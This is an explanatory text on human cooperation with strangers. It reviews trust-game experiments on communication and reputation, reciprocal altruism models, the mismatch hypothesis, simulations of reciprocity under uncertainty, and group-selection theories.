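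The 264 players were students at the University of Minnesota, where Berg and colleagues had run the first experiment. Each played ten rounds of the investment game with ten different partners in another building, for stakes a tenth as large as in that experiment. In some rounds the partners did not communicate. In others each player proposed an amount to send and a share to return by clicking on a table of payoffs. In the rest they could also chat in writing for one minute before making these proposals. Neither the messages nor the proposals were binding.

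| | No communication | Proposals only | Chat and proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sent, out of 10 | 7.66 | 7.71 | 9.21 |
| Average share returned | 45% | 49% | 56% |
| Investor sent everything and got at least two thirds back | about 30% | 34% | 68% |

Even the silent rounds were far more cooperative than the 1995 game, in which investors sent 5.16 and got back 30%. Ben-Ner and colleagues suggest that this was due to low stakes and a payoff table that made it obvious that an equal split means returning two thirds. Chat therefore raised cooperation from an unusually high baseline, which left investors little room to send more.

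Proposals alone had little effect. In the first five rounds, before players had met any other condition, they raised the share returned from 43% to 50%, a difference significant only at the 10% level, and later comparisons were mixed. Chat raised both investment and returns in most comparisons with silence. The increase was not significant for the amount investors sent when the silent rounds came second, or for the share returned by players who had first used proposals only. Chat worked partly by helping more pairs agree on a plan. In the first round, 82% of pairs who could chat reached an agreement, compared with 55% of those who could only make proposals. People also kept agreements more often after chatting. Investors kept theirs 99% of the time, and their trustees then did so 85% of the time, compared with 72% after proposals alone.

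Nearly all the agreements were for the investor to send all 10 and the trustee to return 20. If 85% of trustees comply and the rest return nothing, an investor who sends 10 after such an agreement gets back about 17 on average, so the investors' confidence was justified.

A trustee who keeps such an agreement gives up 20 units that he could have taken anonymously. He may dislike breaking his word, or feel guilty about disappointing someone who now expects the money. Or he may have intended to return it anyway and said so, in which case the chat would help investors find honest partners without making anyone more honest. The chat rounds can't fully separate these explanations. But the share returned rose even though trustees could not choose their partners and nearly all investors sent money in every condition, so talk must have changed what some trustees did.

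In the chats, questions about the other person and small talk made no measurable difference, which counts against the idea that any human contact is enough. Trustees who gave an explicit assurance, such as "you have my word", returned about 7 percentage points more than others who had received the same amount, though this difference is significant only at the 10% level. Among pairs who could chat, trustees broke 13% of the agreements they had first made in words and 22% of those they had made only by clicking. Trustees who broke at least one agreement scored higher on a questionnaire that measures willingness to manipulate others.

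Agreements, like fines, worked badly when the investor was greedy. An investor could propose that the trustee return 25, which would still leave him 5 better off than if she had sent nothing. Investors hardly ever proposed this, and in the four cases where the trustee agreed and the investor sent the money, he kept the agreement once.

Keeping these promises cost trustees little, since 20 units were worth $2. With the original stakes it would cost them $20, and more of them might break their promises.

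In a related experiment, Ben-Ner and Putterman (2009, *Trust, communication and contracts*) let players sign contracts if they chose to. Selfish players should all have paid the moderate cost of a binding contract, but many players preferred to do without one. Communication still increased investment and returns.

### Cooperation that was there already

In Shanghai, investors without records sent money 45% as often as investors who could see who had repaid, and trustees without records repaid 36% as often. In the Minnesota sessions, investors sent 83% as much without a chat as they did after one. These comparisons may seem to separate the cooperation that comes from incentives from the cooperation that comes from character.

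Such fractions assume that a new incentive adds to existing motives without changing them, which is not always true. The fine gave selfish trustees a small reason to return more, yet the average share returned fell. A record could also displace good will, so that some trustees who repay to protect their record would have repaid without one. The repayment rate without records is therefore better evidence of good will than the increase that records produce. Trustees in Shanghai repaid about one investment in four when no later partner could know, so records cannot explain those repayments.

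Adding a real record nearly tripled repayment. It should have changed little if players treated every encounter as though it might be repeated or observed, as the mismatch hypothesis supposes. Players also responded to the approaching end of the game. In the strong-enforcement market, effort stayed high for ten rounds and fell in the last five. When Bartling and colleagues extended two markets to 25 rounds, effort stayed high for ten rounds longer. Some of the trustees who had seemed reciprocal were evidently trying to protect their next wage.

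But people do not fully adjust their behavior when the situation changes. After ten rounds, Bohnet and Huck moved all the players into anonymous rounds with changing partners and no records. Trustees who had come from fixed partnerships were more trustworthy there than the others, although they no longer had a reputation to protect. In Minnesota, investors who had been able to chat sent more in the silent rounds that followed (8.1 units, against 7.3 among players who began in silence), and their trustees returned somewhat more. In Shanghai, trustees with a record still repaid 41% of the time in the last six rounds, when a good record was losing its value. Trustees without records repaid only 33% of the time even in their first six rounds, before any disappointment had set in. Players may have carried over a habit, or they may have learned that their fellow students were decent and deserved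 the same in return.

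## Do the results contradict theories of reciprocal altruism?

Reciprocal altruism explains costly help by the repayment it brings, but many anonymous trustees returned money when they could expect no repayment. Their behaviour refutes the theory as an account of how people decide, but may not refute it as an account of how natural selection shaped the feelings that people bring to a decision.

### What the theories claim

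Trivers (1971), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, asked how natural selection could favour helping others, when a helper seems bound to leave fewer descendants than a neighbour who accepts help and gives none. In his model, selection can work against the neighbour, because by not returning help he loses the help he would have received later. Trivers applied the model to fish that clean other fish, to the warning cries of birds and to people. He also concluded that in people, gratitude, sympathy, trust, suspicion, trustworthiness and aspects of guilt are adaptations that regulate the exchange of help.

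In 1981 the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton analysed reciprocal altruism as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In its simplest version, a player who helps loses c and the partner gains a larger amount, b. Both players decide whether to help in each round, and another round follows with probability w. A player using tit for tat helps in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

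Suppose that c is 1 and b is 3, and that a player faces a partner who uses tit for tat. If she always helps, she earns 3 − 1 = 2 in every round, or 2/(1 − w) in total. If she never helps, she earns 3 once and nothing afterwards. If she alternates, refusing first and helping in the next round, she earns 3, then −1, then 3 again, and so on, for a total of (3 − w)/(1 − w²).

| Chance of another round (w) | Always helps | Never helps | Alternates |
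|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.9 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 3 | 11.1 |

Helping pays best once w is above one third. In general, a player who always helps earns (b − c)/(1 − w) and one who never helps earns b, so helping is better when

w > c/b.

Alternating leads to the same condition. As Nowak (2006) states it in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, the chance of another encounter must exceed the cost-to-benefit ratio of the act.

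If the condition holds, reciprocity can survive once it is common. A single player using tit for tat among people who never help loses 1 to each new partner and gains nothing. A small cluster of such players can still spread if they meet one another often enough. With w at 0.9, a pair of them earns 20 each, so they come out ahead even if only about one partner in twenty also plays tit for tat. Mistakes are another problem, because if one of two tit-for-tat players refuses by accident, the two can go on retaliating for a long time. Nowak describes a more forgiving version that still helps with probability 1 − c/b after a refusal, which is two times in three with these numbers.

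People also help strangers whom they will not meet again, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund extended the theory to these cases. In the model of *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998), the same two individuals need never meet twice, and people help those who have helped others. Suppose that everyone helps a stranger unless they know that he has refused someone, and that they know his record with probability q. A person who always helps gains 3 − 1 = 2 per round. One who never helps still receives help from those who don't know him, so he gains 3(1 − q). If q is 0.2, he earns 2.4 and does better than the helper. If q is 0.5, he earns only 1.5. The condition is the same as before, with the chance of knowing a reputation in place of the chance of meeting again:

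q > c/b.

This simple calculation leaves out a difficulty that Nowak and Sigmund (2005) discuss in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*. Someone who refuses to help a cheat may look like a cheat to the next person, so a selfish player has no reason to discriminate. People can avoid this by treating such refusals as justified, but then they need to know the record of the person refused and the records of the people he dealt with. Ohtsuki and Iwasa examined all 4,096 strategies possible when reputations are either good or bad. Only eight both led to cooperation and could resist every rival strategy, and all eight distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones.

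An investor's transfer counts as help in these models, since she gives up a dollar and the trustee gains three. The ratio of her cost to his benefit is one third, which equals both the break-even share and the lowest chance of another round at which selfish players could sustain investment in the first section's example. In the anonymous one-shot game, w and q are both zero. If people had only ever met under those conditions, the models imply that selection would have removed anyone inclined to send or return money. But people have not lived that way, and the models do not predict what they will do when an experimenter briefly imposes such conditions.

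### Reasons and causes

The term "reciprocal altruism" is used for two claims. The first is that people's reason for helping others is that they expect to get something back. The second is that people came to have a disposition to help, and the feelings that go with it, because in the past those who had them usually got something back.

The investment game directly tests the claim about reasons. A trustee who understands and believes the rules and still returns money must have a reason other than expecting repayment. So the claim is false of many trustees. It may well be true of others, such as those in Minnesota who returned $1 or nothing, and it explains why records raised repayment in Shanghai.

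The game provides only indirect evidence about why reciprocity evolved. People eat because they are hungry, and hunger evolved because eating kept their ancestors alive. Finding that diners rarely think about survival would not refute this account. Similarly, a trustee may return $15 out of gratitude, which may have evolved because grateful people attracted more help. Trivers's list of emotions suggests that he expected such feelings to motivate people.

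Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, use a stricter definition, under which a reciprocal altruist helps only when he expects a net benefit in the long run. They illustrate this with an all-or-nothing game much like Cox and Deck's. The players get 5 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does. If only the first player cooperates, he gets nothing and the second gets 7. When the first player has cooperated, a strong reciprocator cooperates too and accepts 5 instead of 7, while a reciprocal altruist takes the 7 because the game ends there. Fehr and Henrich report that in many experiments of this type, 40% to 60% of second movers behave like strong reciprocators, and a group of similar size always keeps everything.

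By this definition, reciprocal altruists cannot explain the result if players can understand a one-shot game, a condition that Fehr and Henrich add. The dispute is about that condition. Someone can understand the rules well enough to explain them to a friend and still have feelings that evolved for a different kind of encounter.

### The mismatch hypothesis

Elizabeth Hoffman, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith suggested in 1998 that players bring to the laboratory a habit of reciprocity that evolved for dealings with people they would see again. Others have since developed this into the mismatch hypothesis, which also covers habits that evolved because other people were usually watching. Burnham and Dominic Johnson state it most boldly in *The Biological and Evolutionary Logic of Human Cooperation* (2005). Advocates of strong reciprocity had argued that one-shot cooperation is a newly documented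 part of human nature, is adaptive, and evolved because cooperative groups outdid others. Burnham and Johnson reply that it is not new, is maladaptive, and evolved through selection between individuals.

"Maladaptive" here means that the behaviour now, on balance, reduces people's reproductive success. It doesn't mean that the trustee was foolish to return the money, and he may be glad he did.

In *Game theory and human evolution* (2006), Hagen and Hammerstein criticise the competing explanation, that competition between groups with different social norms made people care about others. They conclude that the experiments instead show the limits of the models of the mind that economists and evolutionary biologists tend to assume. For example, an economist who writes down the payoffs of a one-shot game assumes that the player's mind responds to exactly that game. Price (2008) argues that the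 literature on strong reciprocity provides unique and useful data but makes no convincing case that human cooperation required group selection.

Trivers himself answered the critics in 2004 by comparing a player in these experiments to someone watching a horror film, who is frightened even though she knows that nothing on the screen can hurt her. On this view, asking players whether they understood that the game was one-shot doesn't test the theory, since they can understand this perfectly and still feel grateful or guilty.

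### Do players treat one-shot games as repeated ones?

Fehr and Henrich reply that if people's cooperative feelings were the same towards strangers and lasting partners, people should treat both in roughly the same way, but they don't. Simon Gächter and Armin Falk had players in a game similar to the investment game either meet ten different partners once each or deal with the same partner ten times. Second movers were much more cooperative with a lasting partner. Claudia Keser and Frans van Winden found the same in a game where groups contribute to a common project. When Fehr and Gächter let players in such a game punish one another, people contributed 95% of their money in lasting groups and 60% to 70% when the groups changed.

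People also respond quickly to the chance to build a reputation. Fehr and Urs Fischbacher ran ultimatum games in which each person played ten rounds, each against a different opponent, under two conditions. When opponents could see a responder's past vetoes, a reputation for toughness brought better offers. In that condition, 82% of responders immediately raised the lowest offer they would accept, and nobody lowered it by a statistically significant amount.

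These results refute the simplest mismatch hypothesis, that people cannot tell the two situations apart. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which people adjust only partly. That version would explain why the Shanghai trustees repaid much more often with a record but still sometimes repaid without one. So would the theory that some people are strong reciprocators and others are selfish and repay when it benefits them.

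Perhaps players cooperated because they doubted the experimenter. If a trustee thinks there is a small chance that his partner will learn who he is, it may be prudent to cooperate a little. After a series of one-shot games, Fehr and Henrich asked 120 people whether they had assumed that they would meet new partners each time and remain anonymous, and 96% said yes. The questionnaire was worded so that any misunderstanding would be the fault of unclear instructions, which made doubts easy to admit. But it could detect only doubts that people were conscious of and willing to report. Fehr and Henrich object that anyone who attributes cooperation to unconscious doubt needs to say how that doubt works, because otherwise no evidence could count against the explanation.

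They also asked 172 students whether they felt angrier at being cheated by a long-term partner or by a stranger. About 80% said that the long-term partner made them much angrier. This suggests that at least one of the emotions in question depends on the relationship. But people may still feel some anger at a stranger, which is all the mismatch hypothesis requires.

Finally, Fehr and Henrich cite how people respond to prices. When Fehr, Gächter and Georg Kirchsteiger made rewarding or punishing a partner five times as expensive, players did less of both from the start, before they could have learned from experience. Their partners expected this and cooperated less. Players in these experiments receive their earnings only at the end, so they must have worked out what the higher cost meant. Fehr and Henrich find it hard to believe that an inaccessible mechanism produces behaviour that responds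 so quickly to conscious calculation.

This argument is weaker than the comparison of one-shot and repeated games. People buy less food when its price rises, though they may be just as hungry. Similarly, a trustee could weigh his gratitude against the money it costs him, even if his sense of gratitude evolved for lasting partners.

One finding doesn't fit any of these accounts neatly. Nowak and Sigmund describe a variant of the investment game with two investors and two trustees, in which each trustee can return money only to the other trustee's investor, without knowing how much she sent. Trustees returned no less than when they could repay their own investor. Gratitude aimed only at the person who had trusted them would not explain this, so they either misdirected their gratitude or were simply generous. Nowak and Sigmund add that passing kindness on to third parties is too diffuse to keep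 cheats from taking over, unless people form short, closed loops of giving. This behavior is therefore at least as hard to explain by individual selection as repaying one's own investor.

### Did our ancestors meet strangers?

If dealings with strangers were common in the past, people should have evolved to handle them, and evolutionary unfamiliarity could not explain mistakes by modern players. Fehr and Henrich argue that such dealings were common, based on descriptions of recent hunter-gatherers, mainly nomadic peoples who live in bands of about 25 and often move between them.

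The !Kung of the Kalahari desert maintain long-term gift-exchange partners, and an adult with mature children has about 24 of them. In hard times a family may travel 200 kilometres to stay with one of them for weeks, sharing water and meat with others in the camp whom they hardly know. To keep up these ties, a person had to cover at least 10,000 square kilometres, an area with more than a thousand inhabitants. During a severe drought in 1952, seven groups gathered at a water hole that many of them had not used in living memory. Peoples across a vast region of Australia had elaborate rituals for admitting strangers to a camp, and usually killed those who didn't perform them. Several of Magellan's sailors died that way in Tierra del Fuego when they approached a camp in search of food.

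Fehr and Henrich add that the encounters need not have been strictly one-shot. In their example game, cheating a cooperative partner gains a player 2 once (7 instead of 5) and costs him 3 in every later round (2 instead of 5). Even if the victim never cooperates again, cheating pays whenever the chance of another round is below

2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4.

The chance of meeting again needed for selection to favour cooperation is higher when cheating is more tempting, as it would be in a famine. If ancestral people had a 0.9 chance of seeing some partners again and a 0.2 chance of seeing others, selection would have favoured those who cooperated with the first group and cheated the second. A person who knows to cheat when the chance is 0.2 should find it even easier to do so when the chance is zero.

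The ethnographic evidence shows that strangers met and that these meetings mattered, but most of it concerns deciding whether a stranger is dangerous. Someone can be very good at that without having learned to exploit a stranger who has just been kind. A guest in a gift partner's camp was also far from anonymous, because others could see what he took and his host would hear about it. The cases closest to the investment game are chance meetings in the Australian desert, which Fehr and Henrich say sometimes led to an exchange of goods or information and sometimes to violence. Nobody knows how often someone in such a meeting received something valuable and could walk away with it unseen.

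People also find it difficult to estimate whether they will meet someone again. Cheating a future partner by mistake is worse than repaying a stranger by mistake, because it loses a long series of exchanges rather than one payment. Selection may therefore have left people with a bias towards cooperation even if strangers were common. The experimenter removes the uncertainty by telling the players that they will never meet again, but it is unclear how much this instruction weakens a bias that evolved so long ago.

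Fehr and Henrich also argue from evidence on other primates. Many live in small groups, meet the same unrelated companions every day and have many chances to build reputations, yet nothing close to strong reciprocity has been found among them. In zoos, where groups are unnaturally large, they don't mistakenly cooperate with strangers. If repeated dealings were enough to produce a disposition to cooperate that is misapplied to strangers, other primates should have it too. They may have less of a disposition to misapply because they cooperate much less with unrelated companions in the first place, but then something besides repetition must have made people so cooperative. Fehr and Henrich conclude only that the mismatch hypothesis is incomplete.

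### What each side would need to show

The mismatch hypothesis makes few predictions that its rivals don't share, and Fehr and Henrich complain that nobody has stated it in a form that evidence could refute. To support it, its defenders would have to find cues of repetition or observation that change behaviour even when players know the cues mean nothing. The pictures of eyes were a cue of observation, but they didn't make trustees return more. The case for the hypothesis would also be stronger if people who have long experience of one-shot dealings, and who believe the rules, still cooperated less as cues of a shared future disappeared.

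The hypothesis must also explain why some people keep everything. Fehr and Henrich ask why about half of second movers behave selfishly in the laboratory if everyone inherited a psychology that misfires there. The question is fair, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis. Trivers saw each person as having both altruistic and cheating tendencies, whose expression depends on development, so two people with the same inherited capacities could behave differently in the same game.

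Defenders of strong reciprocity reply to the mismatch hypothesis with evidence that our ancestors often met strangers. This evidence makes it harder to see one-shot cooperation as a mistake, but it also creates a problem for them, because people who repaid strangers would have repeatedly lost out to people who repaid only lasting partners. The defenders therefore need a process that made up for the loss, such as competition between groups, and evidence that it was strong enough in human prehistory.

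Direct evidence of that kind is scarce. Rosenberg and Linquist (2005), in *On the Original Contract*, ask if archaeology, primate studies and gene comparisons can test the historical accuracy of such models. They expect gene sequences to be the most useful, even if cooperation is a product of culture. Alexander (2005), in *The Evolutionary Foundations of Strong Reciprocity*, accepts that people often act as strong reciprocators but doubts that they evolved specialised mental machinery for it, and thinks the foundations are more likely cultural than biological. Researchers still disagree. Qirko (2021), in *The Role of Culture in Evolutionary Theories of Human Cooperation*, sorts them into two camps, one that posits evolved capacities for genuine altruism and one that explains cooperation by how individuals make decisions.

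### A habit from daily life

The mismatch may have arisen within a lifetime instead of over thousands of generations. Most people deal mainly with family, colleagues and neighbours, and usually benefit from cooperating with them. They might make cooperation a habit and carry it into the laboratory. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak proposed this in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012). They reasoned that if cooperation is a habit, people should cooperate more when they act on their first impulse and less when they have time to notice that selfishness would earn them more.

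Rand and colleagues tested this with a one-shot game for groups of four. Each player chose how much of her money to put into a common project, and the experimenters doubled the total and divided it equally, so she got back only 50 cents of each dollar she contributed. Players who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than those who had to wait at least ten seconds. In a further experiment, intuition promoted cooperation only among players who described the people in their daily lives as cooperative, as one would expect of a learned habit, and only among those new to such experiments.

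In 2017 Samantha Bouwmeester, Peter Verkoeijen and colleagues published a replication by 21 laboratories with about 3,600 participants, all following a plan registered in advance. They repeated one of the original laboratory experiments, with the following results:

| Extra contribution under time pressure, in percentage points | Original experiment | 21 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as randomly assigned | 8.6 | −0.4 |
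| Only those who kept to the time limit | 15.3 | 10.4 |

The second row compares different kinds of people, so its apparent support for the original finding may be misleading. In the replication, 66% of those under time pressure took longer than ten seconds, while fewer than 8% of those told to wait answered too early. Dropping the players who missed these limits leaves only a third of the time-pressure group but nearly all of the other. If cooperative people decide faster, that third will be unusually cooperative even if the pressure affected no one. The first row compares the groups as randomly assigned and shows no effect. Bouwmeester and colleagues concluded that the pattern fits this kind of selection and no effect of time pressure.

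The opposite worry is that telling people to decide quickly cannot have much effect if most of them ignore the instruction. In 2018, Ozan Isler, John Maule and Chris Starmer used a procedure that got far more players to answer in time, and they found more cooperation under time pressure. But the wider evidence is weaker. In 2020, Amanda Kvarven and colleagues pooled 82 experiments that used time pressure or other ways of making people rely on intuition, such as giving them a second task. They found a small positive effect overall, but no detectable effect once they excluded six experiments that told people to rely on emotion instead of reason. Those six are the least convincing of the set, because a player told to follow her emotions may also guess that the researcher hopes to see kindness.

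Time pressure may fail to reveal a habit, because people could follow one as readily after a minute's thought as after a second's. Carry-over from one game to another is more direct evidence. Bohnet and Huck's trustees stayed more trustworthy after leaving a fixed partnership. Alexander Peysakhovich and Rand reported in 2016 that people who had just played repeated games that favoured cooperation were more generous and trusting in one-shot games than people whose repeated games had favoured selfishness. If a single session can do this, years spent among reliable or unreliable people may do more, which could explain some of the large differences between countries in what trustees return.

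## How could cooperation with strangers have evolved?

A habit learned among reliable people may explain why someone returns money to a stranger, but people must already be able to form such habits and feel bound by them. Evolutionary theorists have therefore modeled populations, mathematically or in computer simulations, in which a willingness to help strangers spreads even though helpers give something up. These models show that a process could have worked under certain conditions, but not that our ancestors lived under those conditions.

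### Uncertainty about meeting again

People seldom know for certain that they will never see someone again. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, simulated how natural selection acts on people who have to guess whether they will meet a partner again. People lose much more by mistakenly refusing a lasting partner than by mistakenly helping a stranger.

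A short calculation shows how unequal these errors are. Helping costs c and gives the partner b. With probability p, the pair will meet for n further rounds. The partner uses tit for tat, and anyone who refuses at the first meeting goes on refusing. Helping costs c at the first meeting, whatever the partner does, and gains b − c in each further round, so it pays when

p × n × (b − c) > c.

If c is 1, b is 3 and n is 10, p only has to exceed 1/20, or 5%, so someone who is 94% sure that she will never see her partner again should still help him.

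The calculation assumes that the partner is willing to reciprocate. If only half of partners are, p must exceed 10% for helping to be worthwhile, and if none are, it never is. The argument can explain why reciprocators are generous to strangers, but it assumes that reciprocators already exist.

This argument applies to both roles in the investment game. Suppose that investors send $10, that honest trustees return half of the tripled money, and that an investor never deals with a cheat again. A trustee who returns half gives up $15 now but can earn $15 in each later round. If there would be ten later rounds, he should return half when p, the chance that the two will meet again, is above 10%. If half of all trustees are honest, an investor loses $2.50 on average at a first meeting and expects to gain $25 × p from later ones, so she should also cooperate if p is above 10%.

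Each of Delton and colleagues' simulations followed 500 agents per generation for 10,000 generations. Agents formed random pairs and played a prisoner's dilemma, either once or repeatedly. Before playing, each agent saw an imperfect clue, a number that tended to be higher in repeated games. A traveller might get a similar clue from how far he is from home or from a stranger's accent. Agents then either played tit for tat or never cooperated. Those who earned more left more offspring, who inherited their tendencies with occasional small changes.

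In one version, agents judged the odds as accurately as the clue allowed. What evolved was how often they helped when they had concluded that a game was probably one-shot. This began near zero, as standard theory recommends. With a benefit of three times the cost and half of all games one-shot, it rose as follows:

| Chance that a game judged one-shot continued | Average rounds in a repeated game | Chance needed for helping to pay | How often agents helped |
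|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5 | 12.5% | 87% |
| 16% | 10 | 5.6% | 96% |
| 7% | 10 | 5.6% | 47% |

The third column comes from the formula above, where n is one less than the average number of rounds. In the last row, the actual chance is just above the chance needed, so helping brings little advantage. This may be why agents settled near one half.

In the other version, agents always acted on their beliefs, and selection changed how much evidence they needed before believing that a game was one-shot. They evolved to help in about 60% of one-shot games and to refuse in only 1% of repeated ones.

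Delton and colleagues varied the share of one-shot games from 10% to 90% and the benefit of cooperation from 1.5 to 10 times its cost. Generosity in one-shot games evolved in most cases, even when agents sometimes refused by accident and their partners never forgave them. The main exceptions were conditions in which cooperation could not survive in repeated games either, for example when these lasted only two rounds on average and the benefit was less than twice the cost.

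Fehr and Henrich thought defenders of the mismatch hypothesis had not stated a mechanism, and these results provide one. The results also weaken the questionnaire evidence against the hypothesis. Nearly all players said they had believed the game was one-shot, but agents in the first version believe this too and still help.

However, these agents believe only that the game is probably one-shot, and their clues leave a 7% or 16% chance that they are wrong. Delton and colleagues' model also requires partners to recognise each other. In the 1995 experiment, two players might well have met again on campus, but neither would have known it, so the true value of p was practically zero. A trustee who took the procedure at face value should have kept the money unless something in him responded to older cues, such as being among fellow students.

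Delton and colleagues argue that the mental system that answers an experimenter's questions may have no access to the system that decides whether to cooperate. As evidence, they note that giving fell when Hoffman and colleagues made anonymity visible to the players, and rose when Haley and Fessler displayed eyes on the screen. The effect of eyes on generosity has since disappeared in larger analyses, so this part of the argument has less support than it had in 2011.

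The model also depends on how often our ancestors had one-shot dealings. Delton and colleagues suggest that among hunter-gatherers living in bands, the share was probably about 1%, a tenth of the lowest figure they simulated. The evidence Fehr and Henrich collected on meetings between strangers suggests a higher share, but the simulations produced generosity at much higher shares too. *We'll Meet Again*, a study of patterns of social contact, supports the idea that one-shot encounters are rare. It estimates that even someone contacted only once in the previous month has some chance of being contacted again.

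Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016), in *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, tested the importance of repeated interaction among the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines. Sharing was more reciprocal in camps whose membership changed less. Reciprocal altruism predicts this, but the result also shows that people adjust to the chance of meeting again. The more finely they adjust, the harder it is to explain why trustees return money when that chance is zero. If people gave as much when all cues of future interaction were missing as when only some were, uncertainty about meeting again could not explain their giving.

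### What happens after a refusal

In the calculation above, a single refusal ends the relationship. Luke McNally and Colin Tanner objected in 2011 that real people can refuse at first and cooperate later, and that others can forgive them. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, conceded that this would weaken selection for generosity, but thought selection would still favor it. They also pointed out that people in experiments help at a first meeting, so a strategy that always begins by refusing cannot describe them.

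Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, tested the objection by rerunning the simulations with other strategies. One new strategy refuses in the first round and cooperates from then on. Zefferman named it DIMAS, after the thief in the Gospel story who repents on the cross. Suppose that a DIMAS player meets a partner who uses tit for tat:

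- In round 1 he refuses and receives help, so he saves c.
- In round 2 he helps, but his partner copies the earlier refusal, so he misses out on b.
- From round 3 on, both help.

If he refuses, he now loses one round of help instead of the whole relationship. Helping at the first meeting benefits him only if p × b is greater than c, however long the relationship lasts. He loses even less by refusing if his partner overlooks a single refusal. Zefferman added such a partner, tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two refusals in a row.

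| After a refusal at the first meeting | What the refuser loses if they meet again | Chance of meeting again needed for helping to pay (b = 3, c = 1, n = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| The two never cooperate | 20 | 5% |
| He makes amends, and his partner refuses him once | 3 | 33% |
| He makes amends, and his partner overlooks it | 0 | Helping never pays |

When Zefferman allowed only the two original strategies, he confirmed Delton and colleagues' result. When DIMAS replaced permanent refusal, one-shot cooperation became less common. In a third set of simulations, 5% of the population started with tit for two tats, and refusers used a more selective version of DIMAS that stops cooperating with any partner who later refuses to cooperate with it. One-shot cooperation then lost out under all 750 combinations of conditions. The agents evolved to refuse at the first meeting, even when they had strong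 evidence that they would meet again, and to cooperate afterwards.

Delton and Krasnow (2014), in *An independent replication*, reply that their model predicts all of these results. In Zefferman's third set of simulations, refusing first is the best move even in a relationship that is certain to last. An agent therefore loses nothing by mistaking a lasting partner for a stranger, so selection does not favor generosity. Delton and Krasnow add that they never tried to explain how reciprocity began, and that Fehr and Henrich also assume that people evolved to reciprocate.

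The reply is logically sound, but it makes the model's conclusion depend on how people respond to an unfriendly start. Delton and Krasnow illustrate their view with a traveller who refuses to share a taxi with a stranger at an airport and discovers the next day that the stranger heads the department interviewing her. She will lose the job over the refusal only if he bears a grudge. If he laughs and accepts an apology, she had little reason to share the taxi with someone she expected never to see again.

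People react to bad treatment. In Bartling and colleagues' labour market, optimistic investors were more likely to drop a trustee after a poor result. A study of how often a single refusal ends a relationship in small societies would test the model more directly than another one-shot game.

As Zimmermann and Efferson (2017) point out in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, the model also prevents agents from changing their behaviour when they learn more about how long a relationship will last. Once agents can do this, one-shot cooperation does not reliably evolve, because agents who can wait for better information have less need to take a risk based on a first impression.

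Zimmermann and Efferson also argue that the agents are not biased towards cooperation, because they behave as a rational person with the same information would. The formula above illustrates this, since it contains only costs, benefits and odds. If Zimmermann and Efferson are right, the model explains generosity towards people who might return, but gives no reason to expect it from a player who knows that nobody will return.

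### Competition between groups

Zefferman concludes more broadly from the simulations that selection may have favoured people who are good at learning the norms of the society they are born into. A repeated game can settle into many patterns, including one in which everybody helps at once and one in which everybody refuses at first, and a newcomer does best by learning the local pattern. Zefferman adds that a society's involvement in markets and the scale of its cooperative work predict how its members play economic games much better than individual traits do. This argument explains why people conform but not why so many norms are cooperative, which other researchers have tried to explain by conflict between groups.

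A simple example shows the difficulty. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, with 60 helpers in one and 40 in the other. Each helper gives up 1 unit and creates 3 units of benefit, which everyone in the group shares equally.

| | Group with 60 helpers | Group with 40 helpers | Average over both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A helper's gain | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| A non-helper's gain | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.44 |

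The group with more helpers has a higher average gain (1.2 against 0.8), but non-helpers gain more than helpers within each group and overall. Differences between the groups account for only 4% of the variation in who helps. With groups this similar, helping would spread only if each favour created more than 25 times what the helper gave up. For group competition to favour cooperation, something must therefore give cooperative groups a larger advantage, keep the groups different, or reduce what individuals lose by cooperating.

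In 2000, Herbert Gintis proposed that strong reciprocators give their group a larger advantage, because they go on cooperating when a famine or a war threatens to break it up. Members are then less likely to meet again, and if the chance of another meeting falls from 0.9 to 0.2, reciprocal altruism collapses just when the group most needs cooperation. A group that includes some strong reciprocators is therefore more likely to survive. *The Effects of Extra-Somatic Weapons on the Evolution of Human Cooperation* lists group selection under the threat of extinction as one of several explanations for strong reciprocity, along with cultural evolution.

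In 2003 Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson showed how punishment can reduce what an individual loses by cooperating. Contributing to a common project lowers a person's payoff by the same amount however many others contribute, but the loss from punishing defectors depends on how many there are. If punishing one defector lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.1, a punisher loses 5 in a group with 50 defectors and 0.1 in a group with one. When defectors are rare, people who contribute but don't punish are therefore only slightly better off than punishers, and even modest competition between groups can make up the difference.

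Their simulated groups changed through culture, as people copied others who were doing well and groups that lost a conflict adopted the winners' ways. Culture also helps keep groups different, because migrants who learn local customs leave their old ones behind but still bring their genes. Bowles and Gintis developed the argument in their 2011 book *A Cooperative Species*, adding that early humans often fought lethal wars and that customs such as sharing food reduced the advantage of selfish people within a group.

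The standard criticisms of these models come from evolutionary biologists. In a 2011 list of sixteen common misconceptions about human cooperation, Stuart West, Claire El Mouden and Andy Gardner argued that the models are not an alternative to ordinary selection among relatives. Groups remain different only when few people move between them, and members of such groups are also relatives, so helping a group member often means helping copies of one's own genes. West and his colleagues also objected that a costly choice in a one-shot laboratory game does not show that the disposition behind it was costly over a lifetime.

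The first criticism is about how to describe the process and does not change the models' predictions. The second challenges the reason for building the models. If a willingness to cooperate with strangers brought people a net gain over their lives, theorists would not need competition between groups to explain it.

These models also explain sending money in the investment game better than returning it. Sending creates wealth, so a group whose members invest in each other grows rich, whereas returning only moves money between members and leaves the group's total unchanged. Group competition therefore directly favours sending, but it favours returning only because investors would otherwise stop sending or because others would punish a trustee who cheated.

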